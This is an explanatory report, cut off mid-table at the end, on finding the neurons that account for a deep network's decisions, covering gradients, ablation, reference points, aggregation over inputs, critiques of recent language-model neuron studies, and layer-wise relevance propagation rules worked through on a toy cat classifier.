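# Locating the neurons accountable for a deep network's decisions and errors

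## What it means for a neuron to account for a decision

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through many small calculations arranged in layers. Its rules come from training, not from a programmer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often many millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network produces outputs without explanations. Attribution methods try to recover something like a reason by dividing a single output among the parts of the network or of its input and assigning a number to each part.

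Most attribution work divides the output among the pixels of an image. The same arithmetic can score the neurons inside the network. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call this component attribution in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. It came later and drew less interest. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) wrote in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that few people had yet explored it.

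A neuron is "accountable" for a decision when a stated rule gives it a share of the credit for the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced the DeepLIFT method, describes a neuron's contribution as the amount of change in the output that one can "blame" on it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses the word "credit", and its rule passes the credit for an output score backward and splits it among neurons by how much of the output each one supplied. Neither word has a moral or legal sense here, and people are still responsible if a network misreads a scan. Because different rules can split the credit differently, a claim such as "this neuron carries 30% of the score" is incomplete unless it names the rule.

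### Layers, neurons and scores

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines a deep network as a collection of neurons arranged in a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Image networks usually use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer holds one number per class, called the class score or logit. A further step usually converts these scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

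Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, where "neuron" can mean either a whole filter or one position in the feature map it produces. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image. At each position, it multiplies its weights by the patch beneath it and adds up the products, and the results for all positions form the feature map. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 pixels by 11 pixels by 3 colours (Shahroudnejad, 2021, *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*).

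Four neurons and a score are enough to show why credit is hard to assign:

c = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2)

s = 1 − c − 2·a3

The network chooses the class when s is above 0. For example, the class could be "cat", with a1 and a2 responding to a left and a right ear and a3 responding to a beak. Then c roughly signals missing ears, and it stays at zero as long as a1 and a2 add up to at least 1. The equations for c and s come from a diagram in the DeepLIFT paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, except for a3, which this report adds.

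On a clean input, a photograph of a cat with both ears in view, a1 = a2 = 1 and a3 = 0. The forward pass, which runs the calculation from input to output, gives c = ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = ReLU(−1) = 0. Then s = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the network's decision is "cat".

The backward pass runs from the output back to the input and computes the gradient, which for each neuron is the rate at which s changes when that neuron's activation changes by a very small amount. Between neurons in neighbouring layers, the rate is the weight times the slope of the nonlinear function. Across several layers, the backward pass multiplies these factors along each path and adds the products. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when negative, so a ReLU with a negative input passes no gradient back.

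In the cat network, the gradient of s is −1 with respect to c and −2 with respect to a3. The input to c is −1, so the backward signal stops there, and the gradient with respect to a1 and a2 is 0. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every neuron, however many there are, which is a large part of why the gradient is popular.

### Activity, sensitivity and contribution

People who call neurons "important" often conflate three separate questions: how active a neuron is, how sensitive the output is to it, and how much it contributed to the output.

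Activity is the easiest measure to obtain, since the forward pass already computes it. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) tested it against ablation, which means fixing a neuron's activation at a value that stands for absence (zero, its average, or its activation on some neutral reference input) and observing the change in the output. In a network trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 labels, they treated whole filters as neurons and switched each one off by setting its bias to minus infinity, which holds the ReLU output at zero. Across ten top filters for each of 100 images, the correlation between a filter's activation and the drop in the class score was 0.07. In a second network, which rates the sentiment of reviews, it was 0.19. Testing only top filters could weaken any correlation, but other measures did far better under the same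 procedure, so activation itself seems to be a poor measure.

Part of the explanation is the sign of a neuron's outgoing weights. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but its outgoing weights can be negative, so a strongly active neuron may lower the score. The beak neuron, a3, would lower it when active. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, likewise find that the images that activate a neuron most are not always those where it is useful to the prediction.

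Recent work on language models uses activation strength only as a baseline. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by activation strength and found that keeping only the top-ranked neurons restored the correct answer no better than keeping random components (a recovery score of 27.58 against 27.55 on a set of factual sentences). Removing the top neurons degraded the prediction far faster than removing random components, so activation strength carries some information. The poor recovery may be partly because a ranking of neurons leaves out the model's attention heads.

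The gradient measures sensitivity. Montavon and colleagues illustrate its limits with a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car but not what makes it a car, which is the basic question. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph "rooster", although yellow flowers cover part of the bird. The sensitivity map highlights the flowers because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. But the flowers are not evidence of a rooster and did not contribute to the label.

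Someone who wants to break the classifier, however, needs this information. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Shahroudnejad describes one method, which is to choose an image and a wrong class, then keep adjusting the image to raise that class's score until the network is fooled, though the image looks the same as the original. In the cat network, the gradient of −2 identifies a3 as the neuron to activate. Any change to the photograph that raises a3 from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the ears intact lowers s to 0, so the network no longer recognizes the cat. Yet a3 was inactive in the clean decision. Whether the neurons behind correct decisions are also behind adversarial errors is therefore an empirical question. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports an early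 finding that the neurons most sensitive to adversarial inputs contribute most to the misclassification.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates contribution with two investments, x1 and x2, that produce a capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 after ten years. The gradient is 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2, so new money is better invested in x2. But if an investor had put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, x1 would have supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x2 would have supplied $10,000. The contribution of x1 is then more than ten times that of x2, even though the final capital is almost ten times as sensitive to x2 as to x1.

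Those dollar figures come from multiplying sensitivity by the amount present. Montavon and colleagues define relevance in much the same way, counting a feature as relevant if it is present and the output responds to it. They show that for ReLU networks without biases, these products add up exactly to the output. The cat network has biases, and its products don't add up to the output. They are 1 × 0 for each ear, 0 × (−2) for the beak and 0 × (−1) for c, so every neuron scores zero even though the output is 1.

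### One decision, one class, one task

All of this concerns a single input. People also ask which neurons the network relies on for cats in general, or for its whole task, and the answer to one of these questions may not hold for the others. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel (a filter's output) that responds to black eyes and helped to classify one photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. Black eyes also appear in pictures of cats and dogs, so we learn little from this channel's role in that decision about what is specific to the bird. To move from one decision to a class, researchers usually compute the scores for many images of the class and combine them.

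A neuron can strongly affect a network's accuracy on one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that a neuron's class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest, is a poor predictor of how much ablating it harms the network's performance. That seemed to undercut much of the work on interpreting single neurons. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that ablating one unit barely affects accuracy averaged over all classes, but found severe losses for some individual classes. Selectivity predicted these class-level losses reasonably well, which is compatible with the earlier finding about overall performance.

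Networks also differ in how many of their neurons contribute to a decision. In the ImageNet network, Dhamdhere and colleagues could account for a typical classification with 5 to 10 of the 5,484 filters. In the sentiment network, a relatively large share of the 256 filters had influence on every input, and they call its behaviour redundant. Redundancy complicates the most direct check, which is to remove a neuron and see what happens.

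### Dividing the credit

The cat network's two ear neurons are redundant. Removing a1 alone gives c = ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 0, so s stays at 1, and removing a2 alone gives the same result. Removing both gives c = ReLU(1) = 1, so s drops to 0 and the network no longer chooses "cat". This is called saturation. Together, the ear neurons exceed what is needed to keep c at 0, so a small change in either leaves s unchanged, but a large enough reduction in both lowers it. The usual measures give the following values on the clean input.

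| Neuron | Activation | Gradient of s | Gradient × activation | Change in s when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 and a2 together | – | – | – | −1 |

Judged by single ablations, no neuron contributed to the decision. Activation does identify the ear detectors, but it would score them the same in a network whose output did not depend on ears. The gradient identifies the beak detector, which was inactive.

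No other score could match every ablation either. To match the individual removals, the scores for a1 and a2 would both have to be 0, but to match the joint removal they would have to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the scores from five common attribution methods match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. Their proof is about input features, but a hidden layer is the input to the rest of the network, so the same problem arises for neurons. In their 2018 paper on neuron importance, Shrikumar and colleagues make the corresponding point about two methods whose scores for all the neurons in a layer sum to the effect of ablating the whole layer. For a subset of the neurons, the sum only approximates the effect of ablating that subset.

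So one point of score has to be credited to something, and there are several candidates. By symmetry, each ear could get half. One could also credit c, in the next layer, even though its activation is 0. On an input where a1, a2 and a3 are all 0, c would be 1 and s would be 0, so the score rises because c falls from 1 to 0. Fixing c at 1 instead of 0 would therefore be an ablation with a large effect. Or one could credit the constant 1 in the formula for s. This is arithmetically fair, but the constant is the same for every input, so it cannot explain why this photograph scores as a cat and a blank one does not. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT each assign credit by a fixed rule for passing it backward, and their rules do not always agree.

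## Choosing the units, the output and the reference point

Before LRP, DeepLIFT or a competing method can score anything, someone has to choose which units get a score, which output the scores divide, and what state counts as "absent". For a question about a whole task, the scores from many inputs also have to be combined into one number per neuron. These choices matter a lot in practice. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) replaced a maximum with an average at one step of their method. Removing the neurons selected by the original method lowered a model's accuracy by 26 points, compared with 5 points for those selected by the altered version.

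### The unit

In a convolutional network, the smallest unit is one position of a feature map. Scores for single positions show where in the image the evidence was, which is useful for one photograph. They are hard to compare across photographs, because an ear may be in a different place in each. A whole filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears, so it is usually the better unit for questions about a class or a task.

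The simplest way to score a filter is to add up the attributions of its positions. If the method conserves the output, the filter scores have the same total as the position scores. But attributions of opposite sign can cancel, so a filter with +3 at one position and −3 at another gets 0, the same as a filter that did nothing. Taking the largest attribution instead avoids this but gives up conservation.

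Language models need a different unit. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Most are transformers, whose layers each contain an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP computes a long list of activations, each of which scales one fixed vector, and outputs the sum of the scaled vectors. An MLP activation is a natural choice of neuron because setting it to zero removes one vector from the sum. Each entry of the MLP's output mixes the contributions of many neurons, and using these entries as units gives larger circuits (sets of units that together carry out a task) than using the activations.

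In newer models, the product of two numbers, a "gate" value and an "up" value, scales each vector. Yamamoto and colleagues score only the gate, because both values act on the same vector. This still leaves 737,280 MLP neurons in gemma-3-12b-it, a mid-sized model from Google. They also score entries of the attention module's internal vectors.

### The output

A classifier turns its class scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). These probabilities saturate because they can't exceed 1, so once a class is well ahead, further evidence barely raises its probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which adds only 0.01 to the logarithm of the probability. The log-odds, which for two classes equal the difference between their scores, rise from about 4.6 to 13.8. A neuron responsible for that entire rise would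 get almost no credit if probability were the output being explained.

The DeepLIFT paper by Shrikumar and colleagues gives an example in which a neuron's credit even falls as its contribution to the logit rises. Two neurons, x1 and x2, add up to a logit, which a two-class network converts into a probability. At the reference, both are 0 and the probability is 0.5. If x1 = 50 and x2 = 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and x1 gets credit for the whole difference of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still about 1 and each gets 0.25, so x1 gets half as much credit as before although it adds twice as much to the logit.

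Gradients have the same problem. The gradient of a class's probability p with respect to a neuron equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between that class's score and a weighted average of the other classes' scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Averaging these gradients over many inputs therefore gives little weight to the inputs on which the network was nearly certain.

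The class score avoids this. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, adds that logits can reveal components that push a particular answer down, whereas after the softmax such an answer may just sit near 0 along with most others. However, a raw class score also rewards neurons that have no influence on the decision. Suppose four neurons make these contributions to three class scores:

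| Neuron | Cat | Dog | Car | Cat minus class mean | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| n2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| n3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| n4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Neurons n1, n2 and n3 contribute equally to the cat score. But n1 raises every class's score by 3, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(3) and leaves every probability unchanged, so it doesn't explain why the answer is "cat". In their 2018 paper on neuron importance, Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a neuron's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class.

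Using the difference between two classes as the output narrows the search to neurons that help separate them. In the table, n2 might detect fur, which separates cats from cars but not from dogs. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) used the difference between two probabilities to find which feature maps led an image network to rate "sports car" above "convertible". The most influential one usually responded to the car's top. When they measured influence on "sports car" alone, the two most influential units picked out a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cautions that a difference can grow because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong answer's score fell. Neuron n4 gets full credit for "cat minus dog" even though it doesn't raise the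 cat score.

The choice of output measure can change where a network's knowledge appears to be stored. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 XL on factual recall by copying MLP outputs from one run of the model into another and observing the effect. More of the effect appeared at the last token of the sentence's subject when it was measured by probability than by logit difference. The ratio used to compare them was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference under one way of corrupting the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 under another.

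Measuring probability automatically excludes neurons like n1, and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* points out that it allows comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. For ranking neurons, though, a score difference or a mean-subtracted score seems the safer default.

### The reference

DeepLIFT and the path-based methods, such as conductance, explain a difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference. If the two outputs are equal, there is nothing to divide. The cat network, with c = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2) and s = 1 − c − 2·a3, gives s = 1 on the photograph with both ears in view. How much of that needs explaining depends on the reference:

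| Reference | a1, a2, a3 | c | s | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank photograph | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average photograph | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same cat, one ear covered | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A bird | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Zero is the most common reference point, often by default. Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. If P(u) is the output when the activation is u, a straight-line approximation gives P(u) − P(0) ≈ u × (slope of P at u). But a neuron's activation on an empty input may not be zero. Neuron c gets no credit for the cat photograph when the reference is zero, but all the credit when the reference is its activation on the blank photograph.

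DeepLIFT avoids the mismatch by running a reference input through the network, which sets every neuron's reference at once. A black image works well for handwritten digits, where black is the background. In photographs, black is often part of the content, so scores measured against a black image would partly miss a black cat. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the original sequence, averaging the scores over several shuffles.

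Using the dataset mean as the reference point removes whatever all inputs share, but the mean may describe a state that never occurs. Suppose half the photographs show both ears and half show none. Running the average input (0.5, 0.5, 0) through the network gives c = 0 and s = 1. This is the same s as for the cat photograph, so there is no difference to explain. Averaging the activations directly instead gives c = 0.5 and s = 0.5. The two methods give different results because the ReLU is not linear.

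A matched counterfactual is an input that differs from the original only in the aspect of interest. Using one as the reference makes the question as specific as possible and, if the match is good, probably gives the most useful answer. It can also assign credit to inactive neurons. With the bird as the reference, the beak neuron receives 2 of the 3 points even though it is inactive on the cat photograph. This makes sense as an answer to "why a cat and not a bird?", but much less as an answer to "what in this photograph looks like a cat?". Covering one ear is a sensible edit, but because of saturation it leaves the output unchanged, so the output on the reference should be checked before anything is scored.

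### From single inputs to a task

To find the neurons behind a task, one has to combine scores over many inputs. The obvious method is to average them with their signs. Here are made-up scores for three neurons on four inputs:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean | Mean absolute value | Maximum | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
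| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Neuron A helps on half the inputs and hurts on the other half, so the signed mean ranks it last. The mean absolute value ranks it first but doesn't show whether it helps or hurts. The maximum ranks C first because of a single input. Counting how often a neuron makes the top k (here k = 1) is less sensitive to such outliers but ignores the size of the effect, so A's 3 and C's 8 each count once. A reasonable compromise is to keep positive and negative effects separate, as Leino and colleagues do when they pick some neurons with the most positive average gradient for a class and some with the most negative.

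Their results suggest that averaging within one class is fairly safe. When they switched off neurons in a fully connected layer in order of importance, the class output fell almost as fast with one ranking for the whole class as with a separate ranking for each image. They also kept only selected neurons in a layer of 4,096 and measured the share of the class's images that the network recognized. For "chainsaw", the share was 14% with the full network, 71% with neurons chosen by gradient, and 21% with neurons chosen by activation. They tuned the number of neurons to get the best result, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

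In a language model, each neuron also has a separate activation at every token, so the same problem appears within a single input. Yamamoto and colleagues take the maximum over tokens, because only a few tokens in a question carry cultural content. Taking the mean produced the much weaker list of neurons mentioned at the start. But the maximum hides the tokens at which a neuron had a harmful effect, and it tends to grow with the length of the text.

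### Culture, legal and concept neurons

Three recent studies of language models combine these options differently. Yamamoto and colleagues looked for neurons that support knowledge of cultures. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, compared three legal tests with four on other subjects, such as mathematics and medicine. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons that represent concepts such as hate speech.

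| Study | Output | Reference | Combining inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and colleagues | Probability of the right answer | Zero | Maximum over tokens, then a sum weighted by that probability, minus the same for control prompts |
| Onami and colleagues | Probability of the right answer | Zero | Signed mean |
| Kavuri and colleagues | Log-probability of chosen words | Zero | Average the inputs into one vector, then sum absolute changes |

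The culture study has the most careful controls. Its questions are multiple-choice, for example about common snacks for preschool children in the UK, and its control prompts contain the answer options without the question. Subtracting the control scores removes neurons that only handle the format. A second filter removes neurons that respond to country names. Setting the remaining 8,087 neurons of gemma-3-12b-it to zero lowered accuracy on unseen cultural topics from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 63.6%. Performance on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases didn't drop at all. The effect was less specific to culture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where accuracy on general common-sense questions also fell, from 76.7% to 52.0%.

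The controls seem to have been necessary. Without the country-name filter, masking the selected neurons left Llama unable to name a country mentioned in a short passage (0% correct, against 96% with the filter). The weighting by probability is less convincing. It is meant to give confident answers more influence, but the gradient already contains the factor p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the weight p gives p²(1 − p), which is largest near p = 2/3 and close to zero for answers the model is sure of.

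Which neurons count as "culture neurons" depends on the questions used to find them. When the researchers replaced questions about everyday knowledge with questions about etiquette, they got a second list of about 8,000 neurons, only 1,347 of which were on the first list. Even the top-scoring neuron on the first list had a positive score on just 29% of the questions it was tested on.

Onami and colleagues set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero in seven models, and accuracy on the task used to select them usually fell almost to zero. This may be less informative than the culture result, though it looks more impressive. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 0%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers and may not have lost any knowledge of physics. The study didn't use control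 prompts to exclude neurons that handle the answer format. Silencing random neurons also had erratic effects. On LEXam, a test built from Swiss law exams, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14.2% to 43.6% and cut Gemma-3-12b-it's from 39.8% to 7.4%.

Their comparison across tasks is more useful. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,055 of the 5,570 top neurons were the same for all seven tasks, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had no neurons shared by all seven. Once the researchers removed the shared neurons from the lists, silencing the rest mostly harmed only the task for which they had been selected. This is decent evidence for task-specific neurons, although each test has its own format, and some of these neurons may be specific to the format rather than the task.

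Kavuri and colleagues save computation by averaging 2,000 hateful sentences into one vector before scoring. They feed this vector to GPT-2 large and zero each MLP neuron once, instead of once per sentence. The score is the total absolute change in the log-probability of hate-related words, so it can't distinguish a neuron that promotes those words from one that suppresses them. It also skips the layers after the neuron, so it misses indirect effects.

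Switching off the top 10 neurons left the correct last word in ten hateful sentences with an average probability of about 0.000005. The best competing method, which selects neurons from single sentences, left it at 0.100. However, a single sentence whose last word kept a probability near 1 could produce that average, and the mean log-probabilities were much closer (−12.2 against −10.9). More importantly, the correct word dropped to between 10,000th and 20,000th place in the model's ranking. It should have ranked higher if only the model's handling of hate speech had been impaired, and the study reports no test on harmless sentences or with random neurons.

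Their gender experiment uses a contrast, subtracting each neuron's effect on feminine words from its effect on masculine ones, or the reverse. Switching off a single "female" neuron cut the model's accuracy on women's biographies from 95.1% to 13.9% and left accuracy on men's at 97.6%. Because the model had to choose between "male" and "female", this selective drop would also appear if it had begun to answer "male" nearly every time.

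## Scoring neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class score among a network's neurons using only the values from one forward pass. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it to show which pixels of an image contribute to a classification. LRP scores the hidden neurons before it scores the pixels, so it can also find the neurons accountable for a decision.

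### The backward pass

In the forward pass, neuron i with activation aᵢ contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next layer, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The total input to neuron j, including its bias, is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. LRP then works through the same numbers in reverse:

1. Run the input through the network and store every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen class to its score (before the softmax) and the relevance of every other class to 0.
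3. Split the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Neuron i gets (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ)·Rⱼ from neuron j.
4. Add up what each neuron gets from all the neurons above it. This sum is its relevance, Rᵢ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next layer down, and stop at the layer of interest.

The backward pass gives each neuron its own relevance value, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out. It can therefore stop before the pixels when the goal is to score neurons, and needs to reach them only to produce a heatmap of the image.

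The computing time depends on the number of classes to explain, not the number of neurons. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that LRP takes about as long as one backward pass, and that a GPU can compute hundreds of explanations per second. A poor implementation can still make it slow. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) explained decisions of VGG16, a standard image network. The original CPU-only code took 30 seconds per image, while their own code took 0.18 seconds on a GPU.

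Layers that do more than sum weighted inputs need small additional rules. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, passes all its relevance to that activation. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. If the network's answer is wrong, step 2 can start from the wrong class to find the neurons that supported the error, or from the true class to find those that supported the right answer.

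### Four rules and one worked neuron

The proportional split in step 3 is the basic rule, and the other common rules differ in how they treat contributions of opposite sign. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and receives +3 from one neuron and −2 from another, with no bias, so its total input is 1.

| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ that neuron i gets | Neuron with +3 | Neuron with −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
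| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.25) | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γ·zₖⱼ⁺) | 2.14 | −1.14 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | α·zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here z⁺ = max(z, 0) and z⁻ = min(z, 0). The sums run over all the inputs to neuron j, including the bias. The formulas assume that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU. In this notation, α − β must be 1 to conserve relevance. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β = −1 is the same as β = 1 here.

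The basic rule keeps the signs and sizes of the contributions, but the scores become very large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if two neurons contribute +3 and −2.99, the total input is 0.01 and their scores are 300 and −299.

In a ReLU network, the basic rule also turns out to be something familiar. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, followed relevance through two layers. If k is the output neuron, j a neuron below it and i a neuron below that, the relevance that reaches i through j is

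(aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · (aⱼ·wⱼₖ / aₖ) · Rₖ

The aⱼ terms cancel, and so do Rₖ and aₖ, because the output's relevance is its own activation. This leaves aᵢ·wᵢⱼ·wⱼₖ, which is the neuron's activation times the gradient. The proof requires the denominators to include the biases. Computing gradient × activation therefore gives the basic-rule scores for a ReLU network without dividing by small numbers.

The two methods differ for other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP replaces the slope of the function with the ratio of its output to its input. The slope and the ratio are the same for a ReLU, but for tanh at an input of 3, the slope is about 0.01 and the ratio about 0.33. A saturated tanh neuron therefore still passes relevance down even though it nearly blocks the gradient.

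The basic rule is noisy in deep networks because it closely follows the gradient, which in these networks changes erratically from one input to the next. Samek and colleagues recommend it only for the very top layers.

**The epsilon rule** adds a small number, ε, to the denominator, which loses some relevance (0.2 in the example). The example's ε of 0.25 is large. *CLEVR-XAI* uses 0.001, which would lose only 0.1% here. The loss is greatest for neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of +3 and −2.99 and an ε of 0.25, the shares shrink from about 300 to about 11.5 in magnitude, and 96% of the relevance disappears. Shrinking these shares removes noise and leaves fewer neurons with large scores. But the effect depends on the scale of the activations, so an ε that is harmless in one layer may remove most of the relevance in another.

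**The gamma rule** gives more weight to positive contributions without losing any relevance. As γ grows, its results approach those of the positive-only rule. Samek and colleagues suggest it for convolutional layers, where it can be hard to separate the positive and negative effects of individual inputs.

**The alpha-beta rule** gives the positive contributions a fixed total of α and the negative ones a fixed total of −β. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 give sharp, good-looking heatmaps. The fixed totals are a drawback for scoring neurons because a tiny contribution can get a large score. If the contribution of −2 were only −0.01, its neuron would still get −1, whereas the basic rule would give it −0.003.

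Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, raise a different objection, which is that a very active neuron's positive and negative relevance can cancel. Such a neuron often supplies most of the positive input to some neurons in the layer above and most of the negative input to others, so it gets large relevance of both signs. Their alternative ranks neurons by the size of their contributions regardless of direction, and a negative score means "relatively unimportant". This is a reasonable way to find influential neurons, but it doesn't correct LRP, because a neuron that raises and lowers a score by equal amounts makes no net contribution.

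**The positive-only rule** has no parameter to tune and never produces negative relevance. Samek and colleagues recommend trying it first on an unfamiliar ReLU network and note that it worked very well for pruning (removing unimportant parts of a network). However, it can't identify neurons that lowered the score, and it can assign relevance to neurons that had no effect. Suppose that h1 = n + m, h2 = n and s = h1 − h2, so that s always equals m. If n = m = 1, the basic rule correctly gives n a relevance of 0 and m a relevance of 1. The positive-only rule ignores the path through h2 and gives each of them 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as a general limitation of LRP, since some rules can assign relevance to an input that the output does not depend on.

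### Choosing among the rules

Users usually mix rules, applying the basic or epsilon rule near the output and the gamma or positive-only rule in lower layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that such mixtures reflect the model's behaviour better than any single rule. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that users have to adjust the parameters or the mixture for each dataset. This objection is serious because a user who can choose among many mixtures can choose the one that gives the expected answer.

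Choosing a propagation rule is somewhat easier when scoring neurons, since only the rules above the layer of interest affect its scores. The last hidden layer needs only one propagation step, and the special rules for input pixels never matter. Comparing the rankings from two rules on the same network takes little compute, and I would trust a neuron's high ranking more if both rules agreed on it. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared four rules in this way, holding the model fixed so that any difference had to come from the rule.

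Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory behind the rules, shows that LRP has hidden reference points. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below and measures how far that function falls as the activations move to a reference state. For the basic rule, this state is zero. For the epsilon rule, it is a scaled-down copy of the actual activations, with a scale of ε / (zⱼ + ε) for an active neuron. In the worked example the scale is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, so only the remaining 80% of each contribution counts, and a contribution of 3 becomes 2.4. Gu and colleagues reject the theory because it assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is true only at the output. Samek and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that relevance is the activation times a factor that stays roughly constant for nearby activations. This is more plausible, but still an approximation.

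Networks that multiply neurons together need one more rule. In an LSTM, a type of network for text and other sequences, a "gate" neuron multiplies a "signal" neuron to control how much of it gets through. Samek and colleagues describe three options: give all the relevance to the signal, split it equally, or split it in proportion to the two activations. Giving it all to the signal did best in comparisons on standard LSTMs. But this gives every gate a relevance of 0 by definition, so a score of 0 doesn't mean the gate was unimportant. Transformers raise similar problems and have their own rules.

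### Where the biases go

The cat network from earlier has c = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2) and s = 1 − c − 2·a3. On the photograph with both ears in view, a1 = a2 = 1, a3 = 0, c = 0 and s = 1. The basic rule starts with a relevance of 1 at s and divides it among three inputs:

| Input to s | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
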